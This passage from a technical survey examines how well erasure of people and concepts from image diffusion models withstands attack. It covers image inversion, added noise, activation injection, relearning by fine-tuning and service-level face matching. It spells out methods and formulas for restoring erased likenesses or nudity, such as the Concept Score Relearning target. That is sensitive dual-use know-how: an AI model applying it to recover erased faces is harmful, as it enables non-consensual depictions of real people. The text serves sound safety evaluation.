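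TINA+, a later version of TINA, provides the main results for real people. Xiang and colleagues generated images of Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used the GIPHY detector to help select 50 test cases per person. They then tried to recover each person from models treated with ESD and STEREO. For comparison, they ran five prompt searches, including two black-box searches, PEZ and MMA.

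| Attack | ESD: Swift | ESD: Musk | ESD: Lambert | STEREO: Swift | STEREO: Musk | STEREO: Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 2% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MMA | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 12% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompting4Debugging | 98% | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 98% | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TINA+ | 96% | 98% | 94% | 94% | 46% | 64% |

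For ESD, image inversion adds little, because the two white-box prompt searches had already recovered all three people at least 90% of the time. For STEREO, it reverses the verdict, since a tester who used only prompts would have passed all three models. Adding textual inversion would not have changed the result for Swift, because it also recovered her in 0% of images.

The samples are small. Musk's 46% is 23 of 50 images, which is compatible with a true rate from about 33% to 60%, so his rate and Lambert's may not really differ. Swift's rate is clearly higher than either. The test pictures also came from the original model, so it could certainly draw them. Real photographs might be harder to recover.

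The method has worked on more than one network design and for more than one research group. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, which has a Transformer instead of a U-Net. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 cases. Weng and colleagues, working separately, inverted pictures of everyday objects and animals with a blank prompt. The erased concept returned more than 90% of the time in models without adversarial training.

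### A network that has learned nothing

A negative control in the TINA+ paper undermines the claim Xiang and colleagues made when they introduced TINA, that a successful reconstruction is "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. For the control, they replaced the U-Net with one that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Standard inversion still recovered Swift in 86% of cases, and TINA did so in 88%.

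A simplified case, in which the network always predicts zero noise, shows how this can happen. Each backward step multiplies the latent by $a_t$, which is slightly less than one. After all the steps, the supposed noise is a faint copy of the picture, at roughly 7% of its original strength in Stable Diffusion. Running the model forwards reverses every multiplication and restores the picture without any contribution from the network, and the trained decoder then displays it.

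A faint copy differs from real noise in its "energy", the sum of its squared entries. This is the same quantity that determines the likelihood score above, but TINA+ checks it all along the path rather than only at the end. If the program had mixed the picture with random noise in the normal way, the expected energy at step $t$ would be

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

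TINA+ adds a penalty when the energy falls too far below this value:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{m_t-\lVert z_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{v_t}} - 10\right)^2$$

$v_t$ is the variance of the energy under normal mixing, so the penalty begins ten standard deviations below the expected value. For a latent with an energy of 10,000 at the step where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, normal mixing gives 5,000 + 8,192 = 13,192 on average, with a standard deviation of about 135, so the penalty starts at about 11,800. A faint copy would have an energy of 5,000.

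TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the backward steps, where the calculation is unstable, by adding random noise directly to the picture. On the random network, this change alone reduced Swift's recovery rate from 88% to 60%, and adding the energy penalty reduced it to 0%. The corresponding rates for Van Gogh's style were 60%, 28% and 0%. The rates for ESD and STEREO in the table include both safeguards, so copying of this kind probably doesn't explain them.

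### Whose information is it?

The random network rules out one false result, but it is an easy control to pass because it cannot draw anyone. The model a developer is defending can draw faces very well, and the question is whether it has retained this particular face or is rebuilding it from what the tester supplied.

There are good reasons to distrust the tester's picture as evidence. DDIM sampling is close to reversible and the starting noise has as many entries as the latent, so nearly any picture might have some starting noise that produces it. *A Sampling-Based Domain Generalization Study with Diffusion Generative Models* (2023) reports that a model trained only on dog faces accurately reconstructed pictures of people, churches and astronomical data. Unlike the random network, that model was properly trained, but never on human faces. The experiment predates the energy penalty, which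 might have blocked some of the reconstructions. Weng and colleagues, who use inversion to test erasure, acknowledge that inverted noise "inherently preserves concept-related information".

However, the table also contains evidence that the network contributes part of the face. If the noise carried the whole face, the erasure method should hardly matter, but Musk's rate was 98% with ESD and 46% with STEREO. The detector can't explain the difference, since it recognised him almost every time in the ESD test. Something that STEREO changed in the weights made his face harder to reproduce. This isn't conclusive, because STEREO also lowers image quality in general, and a slightly worse network might blur any face.

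Xiang and colleagues also offer an argument based on activity inside the network. The recovered noise for churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench (a kind of fish) showed little grouping by subject, but the internal activity it produced in the erased models formed clear clusters, as one would expect if the models still held the four concepts. However, a church taking shape in the latent would probably produce church-like activity wherever its details came from, so the clusters are only weak evidence that the models kept the concepts.

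A better control would be to compare the target person with people the model never learned, as suggested for textual inversion. The tester could choose people who are on the detector's list but whom the original model can't draw from their names, then invert photographs of them and of the target person on the same erased model. Pham and colleagues' digit experiment was closer to this design than the random network is.

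Until someone runs that comparison, image inversion refutes the input claim only if the claim is read literally. Inversion is also of limited use to a harasser, who must already have the picture that the model reproduces. Using the recovered noise to edit that picture is a more realistic threat, but it falls under the photo claim.

### Partial images and added noise

A tester can probe a model by giving it less than a whole picture. Lu and colleagues used three probes of this kind on Stable Diffusion 1.4, testing ten kinds of object and three art styles.

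In the first probe, *inpainting*, they blanked out part of a picture of the erased concept and had the erased model fill the gap. The classifier still recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of results, against 77.7% for the unmodified model. Those rates are nearly useless on their own because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the part the model had not drawn. A second program measured how well the filled area alone matched the concept's name. It scored the unmodified model at 29.5, UCE at 26.9 and STEREO at 22.7, which separates the methods better. To adapt this probe to a person, a tester could hide the entire face, leave the clothes and setting, and score only the new face.

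In the second probe, the original model carries out the first five or ten of 50 steps, and the erased model completes the partial image. The third adds extra random noise after every step, without supplying a partial image, so that the image can depart from the path that erasure taught the model to follow. Lu and colleagues ran this probe several times and kept the image that best matched the concept. The table shows how often the classifier found the concept. The erasure methods listed include RECE, which repeatedly finds and erases embeddings that revive a concept, and the task-vector method, which trains a model to draw the concept better and then applies the opposite change to its weights.

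| Method | Ordinary prompt | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

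The half-finished images raise the same dispute as image inversion. The rate at which STEREO produces the concept rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model does five more steps, but those steps may already have drawn the concept's outline. The gradient ascent result is more informative. With the same kind of head start, it still produced the concept only 3.2% of the time, so an outline is not always enough. However, that low rate may partly reflect the damage gradient ascent did to unrelated concepts, which was the greatest of any method.

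Added noise is the cleanest of the three probes because random numbers contain no information about the target. However, keeping the best of several images inflates the rate. Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that added noise can bring a concept back, but it assumes that the erased model retains some trace of the concept, so it can't show that the trace exists.

The choice of sampler also matters for much simpler tests. With the deterministic version of DDIM, the erased models produced the concept close to 0% of the time. With DDPM, a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise at each step, the rate was 13.0% for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. The sampler is an ordinary setting that users can change without attacking the model. If faces behave like these objects and styles, a developer who tests the name claim only with the deterministic sampler could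 get a clean result, while users of another sampler would still see the person. A test of the name claim should therefore cover every sampler that users are likely to choose.

### Signals injected inside the network

Shi and colleagues' SAE-Audit method changes the image model's internal activity while the model generates an image, without changing the prompt or starting noise. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that re-expresses this activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

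The tester gives the original and erased models pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as a cat and a dog on the same street. The program finds features that respond strongly to "cat" in the original model but more weakly in the erased one. It combines 30 of them into fixed directions, using the strength of their responses in the original model, and adds these directions to the erased model's activity at three places in the network. As a control, it applies the same strengths to randomly chosen features.

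Shi and colleagues tested 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. They counted a concept as recovered if the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. They tried two rules for choosing where to inject the signal, and recovered the concept in 40 combinations under at least one rule. These were 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles, logos or fictional characters.

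None of the concepts was a real person. The closest were characters such as Spider-Man, who returned in 55% of images after UCE and 3% after MACE, but he is recognisable by his costume rather than his face. Predicting a celebrity's recovery rate from these results would be unsafe.

The researchers call the main results exploratory because they reused some test scenes while developing the method. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images from a UCE model, against none of 48 with random features. This difference of about 15 percentage points was below their own 20-point threshold. In a separate sample judged by three people, 10 of 20 images showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene, against 1 of 20 in the control. A trial on FLUX with a dog breed found the breed in 11 of 48 images, against 8 of 48 in the control, a difference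 that could easily be chance.

Here the supplied information comes from the original model. The comparison with random features shows that the particular direction matters, but not that the erased model still held the concept. The direction could even produce the concept when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues say it is unresolved how much of the concept the erased model retained. Injecting the same direction into a model trained without any images of cats would help, if the two networks were similar enough for the direction to mean the same thing in both.

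### Training against image inversion

VisualErase responds directly to TINA+ and comes from several of the same researchers. It trains the model to turn noisy pictures of Taylor Swift into pictures of someone else, both with a caption and with a blank prompt. It also trains the model to treat the replacement pictures as the original model did, which limits damage to other images.

Xiang and colleagues report that TINA+ recovered Swift from this model in 6% of cases, compared with 94% for STEREO and 96% for ESD. None of the other six attacks exceeded 8%, and the researchers attribute those attacks' few apparent successes to the detector errors described earlier.

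Their experiments with Van Gogh's style suggest why it works. When they trained only with captions, TINA+ still recovered the style in 66% of images. Training only with the blank prompt cut this to 2%, and using both cut it to 0%. The choice of which weights to change also matters. With the full training procedure, changing only the matrices that produce keys and values left the rate at 46%, compared with 76% for the unmodified model. Changing all the matrices in the cross-attention layers cut it to 2%.

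VisualErase also bears on the dispute about supplied information. The modified model's general image quality, measured by FID, is about the same as the original's, yet inversion rarely reproduces pictures of Swift. Noise alone evidently isn't enough to make every competent model produce any given picture. But VisualErase may have taught the model to avoid her face without removing what it had learned, and that avoidance wouldn't depend on text. Inverting pictures of other women on the same model would show whether the training made inversion worse only for Swift or for similar faces too.

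Swift is the only person in the test, and 6% of 50 cases is three images. The training also used 50 pictures of her, and the model may have learned to redirect only pictures like those, so a stronger test would use real photographs from other sources. It should also vary the prompt, because TINA+ leaves it blank, which is one of the two conditions that VisualErase trains against. A search adapted to VisualErase might also succeed where the standard one fails, as happened with negative prompts.

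## Recovering the likeness by further training

All the tests so far leave the erased model's weights unchanged, but anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further. According to *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), many companies also let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them the weights.

Further training can bring back the target person's face in three ways. Training on other subjects may undo the erasure by accident. Somebody may deliberately train the model to reverse it, or may train the model on photographs of the person. The last method also works for people who were not in the model's earlier training data.

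### Erased people who come back by accident

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods. They then trained each erased model on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities, including Amy Winehouse and Jimmy Carter. They prompted the models with the erased people's names before and after this training, and counted how often the GIPHY detector's top prediction was the person named.

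SDD trains the model to treat the name as a blank prompt, and EraseDiff has a similar aim. SalUn and SHS find the weights that matter most for the unwanted concept and retrain those.

| Method | After erasure | After training on other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
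| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Further training on pictures of ten other people undid nearly all of ESD's erasure. SDD and SalUn had left many likenesses in place before this training, so their results are less informative. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the rate rose from 29.1% to 92.9% for ESD and again stayed below 1% for UCE.

This is better evidence than textual inversion or image inversion can provide, because the training pictures did not include the erased faces. One of the people who returned was the actor Andrew Garfield, and pictures of Jimmy Carter contain no information about Garfield's face. A model that had never learned that face would not start drawing it after training on them, apart from an occasional false match. The erased models must have kept that information, so the retraining claim fails for them.

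The likenesses may still return more strongly in this experiment than they would in ordinary use. Training on captioned pictures of celebrities strengthens the general connection between names and faces, which training on landscapes might not do. The pictures were also generated, probably by the original Stable Diffusion, and if so, training on them would make the erased model more like the original in other ways too. However, for MACE with ten people erased, one-fiftieth of the main experiment's training was enough to bring likenesses back. ESD did worse as the number of erased people grew, but it also failed badly when Suriyakumar and colleagues erased only one.

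Erasure with Unified Concept Editing (UCE) lasted even when all of the model's weights were retrained. One suggested reason is that UCE ties the name directly to a more general phrase, such as "a celebrity", in a single calculation. That would explain why the name stays disconnected from the face, but the face may still be in the model. Textual inversion recovered both actors whom Pham and colleagues had erased with UCE.

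Further training can also make an erased concept appear when nobody asks for it. In the experiments with objects, a prompt for an airplane sometimes produced a car, the erased concept. This was rare, happening on no more than 0.8% of 2,000 prompts for any method, and the researchers did not measure it for people. A tester could check for it with little extra work by also scoring the model's pictures of other people for likeness to the target person.

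Other researchers have found the same weakness in methods that remove unsafe content. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best existing methods largely stopped working after fine-tuning, even when the new data contained nothing unsafe. A developer who erases a person from a model therefore has to repeat the tests after every later update.

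### Why unrelated training disturbs the erasure

Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a much simpler model to explain the accidental returns. It predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in a latent $z_t$ by multiplying the latent by a single matrix $W$, and training minimises the average of $\lVert Wz_t - \epsilon\rVert^2$. Erasure removes a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$ from $W$. Perfect erasure means $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, where $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps only the part of a vector or matrix that lies in those directions.

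The new training pushes the weights in another set of directions, $\mathcal{S}$. The analysis gives a minimum for how much of that push lands in the erased directions:

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W L\rVert \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

$\nabla_W L$ is the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ on a scale from 0 to 1. If the erased direction is north and the new training pushes ten degrees north of east, $\gamma$ is about 0.03 and its square root is 0.17. At a step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.75, the minimum is 2 × 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.17. Only a push due east, at a right angle to the erased direction, would make the minimum zero, and two sets of directions in a large model are unlikely to be at exact right angles.

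A small push can still have a large effect. According to the analysis, a push of a given strength moves the weights further in an erased direction when the new pictures vary less in that direction.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some return is inevitable whenever there is any overlap, which is more than the formula supports. They define $\gamma$ as the smallest overlap, so a single training direction at right angles to $\mathcal{C}$ makes it zero, and the formula then guarantees nothing. The assumption of perfect erasure is a bigger problem. If the erased directions are blank, whatever appears there must come from the new pictures. The analysis can therefore explain why training changes those directions, but not why Andrew Garfield's own face comes back. For his face to return, the model must have kept information about him somewhere else in its weights. The researchers also note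 that their result may not hold for real networks, which are not linear.

### Training to reverse the erasure

Some researchers retrain a model specifically to bring back an erased concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning restored, at high visual quality, objects that had been erased with ESD and UCE. UCE's resistance to unrelated training therefore does not seem to extend to training aimed at the erased concept.

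In September 2026, Tae and colleagues published a method that works on both Stable Diffusion and FLUX. Concept Score Relearning trains the erased model, with weights $\theta$, towards a target calculated from the original model, with weights $\theta^*$:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) + \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\,]$$

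This is the ESD formula with a plus sign in place of the minus. In the earlier example, ESD changed the prediction for the name from 0.5 to −0.1. With $\eta = 1$, relearning restores the original 0.5, and with $\eta = 2$ it overshoots to 0.8. The method needs no photographs, because the original model generates pictures of the concept and the program adds noise to them.

Tae and colleagues tested this retraining on six erasure methods. On average, the share of images with explicit nudity rose from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion and from 7.6% to 50.5% on FLUX. The retrained FLUX models produced explicit nudity more than twice as often as the original, unerased model, which did so in 19.7% of images. A recovery rate from this method therefore doesn't measure how much of a concept survived erasure, because the training can exaggerate the concept as well as restore it.

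They did not test any named person. The closest concept was the generic word "celebrity". With faces, the training itself could also supply the likeness, because both the training target and the pictures come from a model that knows the person. When the researchers replaced the pictures of the erased concept with unrelated ones, the recovery rate for nudity fell from 33.0% to 10.5% on Stable Diffusion and from 38.3% to 2.8% on FLUX. A negative control would show how much of a face comes from the training. The method poses little threat, because anyone who has the original model can already generate the likeness with it.

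Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, found that erasure methods on FLUX work mainly by reducing the weight that the attention layers give to the words for the unwanted concept. Their attack, ReFlux, trains a small add-on that raises this weight again, with penalties to keep the rest of the picture stable. They tested it on 50 people who had been erased with EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX. After the attack, a classifier recognised the erased people in 92.4% of images, compared with 91.7% for 50 people and characters who had not been erased.

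The 92.4% is hard to interpret without a corresponding rate from before the attack. The judge is also weak. Jiang and colleagues trained it on pictures generated by FLUX, so it may have learned the model's usual poses and backgrounds along with the faces. It assigned one of 100 names to every picture, with no option for "none of these". The erased people included Isaac Newton and William Shakespeare, who were never photographed. These problems don't make it likely that most of the recoveries were false, but the exact rate deserves little weight.

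It is also unclear how much of each face came from the erased model. Jiang and colleagues describe sampling the attack's reference pictures from a prompt, whereas Tae and colleagues say the same attack uses real pictures of the concept. If the erased model generated the reference pictures, the returning faces would be strong evidence that it had kept them, but it could have relearned the faces from real pictures.

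The two groups also got very different results when they used ReFlux to restore violent content on FLUX, even though they scored the images with the same classifier. Jiang and colleagues reported success rates of 73% to 90%, depending on the erasure method, while Tae and colleagues got 7% to 39% with their own versions of the erased models. So if a published attack fails on a developer's model, the tester should first confirm that the same code can restore a concept on a model where the attack is known to work.

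Retraining can be quicker than searching for prompts. On FLUX, Jiang and colleagues needed more than 20 minutes to optimise a single prompt, whereas one round of training works for every prompt about the concept.

### Defences that are meant to last

Some newer erasure methods account for later training. ResAlign, by Li and colleagues, simulates many plausible kinds of fine-tuning during erasure and adjusts the weights so that the concept stays suppressed afterwards. An earlier defence, Meta-Unlearning, also simulates later training, but it alters the model so that trying to retrain it on the erased concept damages it. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) objects that this damage occurs whether the person retraining the model is an attacker or a legitimate user.

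*Projected Gradient Unlearning* offers an alternative similar to the analysis of overlap. It first finds the directions in which training on the concepts to be kept would change the model's weights. It then strengthens the erasure using only changes at right angles to those directions, so that later training on ordinary subjects should not weaken it. The paper calls this a guarantee that fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but at best the guarantee covers training that changes the weights only in the protected directions. Training on photographs of the target person would probably change them in other directions too.

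*Erased but Recoverable* introduced SHACE, an erasure method, in November 2026. SHACE first fine-tunes the original model on unrelated subjects to find the attention heads (the parallel calculations that make up an attention layer) whose output stays nearly the same. In erased models, fine-tuning tends to bring the output of these stable heads back towards the original model's, so any erasure stored in them may be lost. SHACE therefore leaves them unchanged and puts the erasure into the rest of the network.

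The main test erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then taught the model to draw a particular dog, using three common fine-tuning methods. The table shows how often guns appeared with ordinary prompts and with UnlearnDiffAtk, the white-box prompt search, as a range across the three methods.

| Method | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | UnlearnDiffAtk, before | UnlearnDiffAtk, after |
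|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 6–24% | 20% | 46–60% |
| UCE | 8% | 10–14% | 36% | 42–56% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 4–8% | 36% | 34–56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 2–6% | 10% | 16–22% |

ResAlign and SHACE perform similarly on ordinary prompts. The difference between them is much clearer with the prompt search, although SHACE also started from a lower rate. On ordinary prompts, SHACE kept its advantage with two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose the heads (4% with both, against 14% and 12% for ResAlign). It also did better than ResAlign when the new subject was a person instead of a dog (4% against 10%).

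A further experiment casts some doubt on the explanation for why SHACE works. Without any protected heads, fine-tuning raised the rate for ordinary prompts from 0% to 34%. Protecting the 30 most stable heads kept it to 6%, but protecting 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones kept it to 4%. Protecting some heads clearly helps, but it may not matter much which ones. Protecting the stable heads did work better against the prompt search, with a rate of 16% after fine-tuning compared with 42% for random heads, but most of that difference was already there before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10% and 34%.

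SHACE's tests covered guns, nudity and Van Gogh's style, but no real person. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased one celebrity and then trained on others, which is probably a harder test than erasing guns and training on a dog. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that neither SHACE nor other methods of this kind can guarantee resistance to deliberate relearning. A developer could cite results like these as evidence that a person's likeness is unlikely to return by accident, but not that nobody can train it back in.

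### Teaching a model a new face

Personalisation methods teach an image model a new subject from a few pictures. DreamBooth changes the model's weights until a chosen word produces the subject. LoRA stores the changes in a small add-on file that is easy to share. These methods need far fewer pictures than the 250 or so in Verma and colleagues' experiment, because they train on one subject and repeat the same pictures many times.

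Before posting a photograph, people can try to protect it with one of several tools that make small changes meant to spoil any training that uses it. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) compares such tools by training on six protected images per subject, which suggests how few pictures an attacker might have. This protection doesn't help with photographs already online, and an attacker can try to remove the changes before training.

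Many people already share models made this way. The Oxford Internet Institute study *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people, most of them on the hosting site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a variant could take as few as 20 pictures.

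Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, another hosting site. These variants can depict a person even if the underlying model cannot, so erasing the person from the underlying model offers little protection against them.

### Comparing the target person with strangers

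The most direct test of the retraining claim is whether the erased model learns a stranger's face through personalisation as quickly as it learns the target person's. No published study appears to have made this comparison for an erased person.

A tester could choose 20 people who resemble the target in age, sex and ancestry, and whom the original model can't draw from their names. The tester would collect the same number of photographs, of similar quality, of the target and each of these strangers, then train a separate copy of the erased model on each person. The tester would measure the recovery rate at several points during training, because measuring only at the end could hide that the target is easier to learn than a stranger. In a hypothetical example, the recovery rate might be 60% for the target and 10% for the average stranger after a short run, but 95% for everyone after a long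 run.

Some faces are easier to learn than others, so testers should compare the target with the whole range of strangers, not just their average. If the erased model treats the target like any stranger, the target has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being the easiest of the 21 people to learn. If the target does turn out to be the easiest, that is moderate evidence against the retraining claim. A larger group would allow a firmer conclusion.

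The word the tester attaches to the face also affects the result. Many erasure methods act mainly on the person's name, so training with that name may first have to overcome the suppression, while training with a made-up word avoids it. Using the real name for the target and made-up words for the strangers could therefore make the target's face seem harder to learn than it is. The tester should give everyone a made-up word, then repeat the test on the target with the real name, because someone trying to restore the likeness can use whichever works better.

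## Testing a service when the user supplies a photograph

The tests so far measure what a model retains about the target person. But removing the person's face from an image editor's weights may make no difference, because the user supplies the face in a photograph.

Developers try to keep uploaded faces recognisable. OpenAI advertised its December 2025 image model as keeping facial likeness consistent across edits. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) reports human ratings of several models at "character editing", using the Elo scale used in chess. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1176, OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 scored 1016, and FLUX Kontext Max from Black Forest Labs scored 843. As models get better at this kind of editing, the claim that a service cannot depict someone from a supplied photograph depends more on the safeguards around the model.

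Some services can also search for images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) includes results for a version with image search. If such a service can find a photograph of a named person, it might produce a likeness from the name even if its weights hold nothing about the face. A test of whether the service can depict someone from their name should therefore run with search both on and off.

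### Two routes for the face

A face can enter an image model in two ways. In the first, the program converts the whole photograph into tokens or a latent, which the model uses to generate the new picture. The model can copy the person's features from this converted photograph, as it copies their clothes and the background. Google DeepMind lists occasional pasting from the user's picture among the known faults of Gemini 3 Pro Image.

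A service can give the model only a face-recognition embedding of the photograph, as Arc2Face, a face generator built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, does. ArcFace, the face-recognition network, reduces the photograph to 512 numbers. The program pads this list with zeros to 768 numbers, the length of a word's embedding in this model, and inserts it where a word would go in a fixed caption, "photo of a … person". The text encoder and U-Net then work as usual. Arc2Face is meant to turn any such list into a matching face, so it doesn't need the person's name.

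Erasing a concept through its words does little to block inputs derived from pictures, as the experiments with inverted images showed. Weng and colleagues also tried a defence called IRECE. While the model generates an image, IRECE finds the region that the original model associates with the erased word and overwrites it with noise. This reduced the return of erased objects and animals by up to 40%. But it needs a word that the original model connects with the target, and most private people have no such word.

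### Redirecting one face to another

Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, tried to make Arc2Face unable to draw one person. They adapted ESD, which trains a model to move away from the target and past its blank-prompt prediction. In Arc2Face, the blank prediction still leads to some generic face, and aiming for it made the pictures worse. PIU aims for a real person's face instead, called the anchor:

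$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_f) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_a) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_f) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_a)\,]$$

Here $c_f$ is the input made from the target's face and $c_a$ is the input made from the anchor's. If the original model predicts 0.5 for the target and 0.3 for the anchor, then with $\eta = 1$ the new model learns to predict 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for the target. With $\eta = 0$ it would copy the anchor's 0.3. That was not enough in a trial with ten people, where the average similarity to the target fell only from 0.76 to 0.56.

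A second term in the objective penalises changes to other people's faces. Training alters only 4.29% of the weights, in the cross-attention layers that best distinguish one person from another. It also mixes embeddings from several photographs of the target, so the change covers a region around the person and not just those pictures. The anchor is a randomly chosen person whose cosine similarity to the target is about 0.2. Closer anchors weakened the erasure, while a more distant one reduced image quality.

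In the main experiment, the researchers erased 50 people from the model, one at a time, with an average of about 15 pictures per person. They trained on 65% of each person's pictures, tested on the rest, and generated 25 test images of each person. They compared PIU with UCE, SISS (which makes a model forget particular training images) and WID (an earlier method for removing identities).

| Method | Similarity to the erased person | Other people's similarity to themselves |
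|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified Arc2Face) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

In the same dataset, the similarity between a photograph and its closest match was typically about 0.8 if both showed the same person and about 0.25 if they showed different people. The score of 0.31 therefore means that faces generated after PIU resembled the target only slightly more than a near lookalike would. ArcFace supplied both the model's input and the scores, which could have made PIU seem more effective than it was, but a second recognition program, AdaFace, also gave 0.31.

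Another of the paper's scores suggests that PIU failed for some people despite this average. The score is the share of other people's images that a classifier identifies correctly, divided by the sum of 0.01 and the share of the target's images that it still identifies as the target. The best possible score is 100, and a single recognised image out of 25 cuts a person's score to 20. PIU scored 88.96. If this is an average over the 50 people, and everyone else stayed recognisable, the classifier must have recognised about six of the 50 at least once. If the score was instead calculated from all the images pooled together, the classifier recognised at most one image of a target. The average seems more likely, because several ten-person trials scored between 90.1 and 90.7, which is close to the average of nine perfect scores and one failure.

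PIU can also change the faces of people other than its targets. In the ten-person trial without the protective term, other people's average similarity to themselves fell to 0.23 and their similarity to the anchor rose to 0.40, so they began to look like the replacement. With the term, the figures were 0.71 and 0.02. But these averages cover people from across the dataset, and the face of a sibling whose embedding lies inside the redirected region could change much more. All 50 targets came from a dataset used to train Arc2Face, so the results may not carry over to a stranger whose photograph a user uploads.

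### Testing the whole service

A claim that a person cannot be depicted even when the user supplies a photograph is usually about a whole service. The service's safeguards can act on the written request, the uploaded picture or the finished image. Each safeguard has a miss rate, the share of forbidden requests that still produce the likeness, and a false-refusal rate, the share of permitted requests that the service refuses.

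The bluntest safeguard is to refuse every photograph of a real person. The service then only has to detect whether a photograph shows a person, without identifying them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives error rates for a classifier of this kind, which OpenAI used to block edits to photographs of children. In a set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 99% of the 2,033 that showed a photorealistic person. About 9.5% of the images it flagged showed no such person, or roughly 210 false alarms among the approximately 1,950 images without one.

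Face matching is more selective. The service stores a face embedding for each enrolled person, compares every uploaded or generated face with those embeddings, and blocks the request if any similarity score exceeds a threshold. Checking finished images also catches likenesses generated from a name in the prompt.

False refusals become more common as the list of protected people grows, just as false matches do with repeated attempts. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a service with 10,000 people on its list would block about 1% of pictures of people who aren't on it. With a million people on the list, it would block 63%. The service would have to raise its match threshold as the list grew, so it would miss more of the people it was meant to protect.

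To test matching for one person on the list, a tester needs photographs of that person other than the ones used to enrol them, and requests that are harmless apart from the identity. The tester should also submit the same requests with photographs of a consenting stranger who isn't on the list. If the service refuses both people equally often, it is applying a general rule, and the test doesn't show whether matching works. Photographs of consenting relatives and lookalikes show how often the service blocks the wrong person. The tester should try each request several times, because the same request can produce different images.

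Safeguards can also tend to miss the same images, so testing each one separately and multiplying the miss rates can make a service look safer than it is. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test across all its policy areas, not just likeness, in which 3,112 hostile prompts led the model to produce 685 forbidden images. The image check caught 598 of these and the prompt check caught 529. Together they caught 658 and missed 27. If the two checks had missed images independently, only about 20 would have got past both.

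### The cost of being on a list

To protect a private person by matching, a service has to store biometric data about them and compute an embedding for every face it checks, including those of people who never enrolled. The stored data is sensitive because Arc2Face can generate a recognisable face from an ArcFace embedding alone. If a list of such embeddings leaked, someone could use it to depict the people who had asked not to be depicted.

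Complaints can require biometric data too. Google requires people who report an unauthorised likeness to complete a selfie verification and a check that they are physically present. If it upholds the complaint, it may restrict the account of the user who made the picture. The restriction may deter people from making more such pictures, but it doesn't show that the service will refuse the next request for one.

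### Opt-outs and consent

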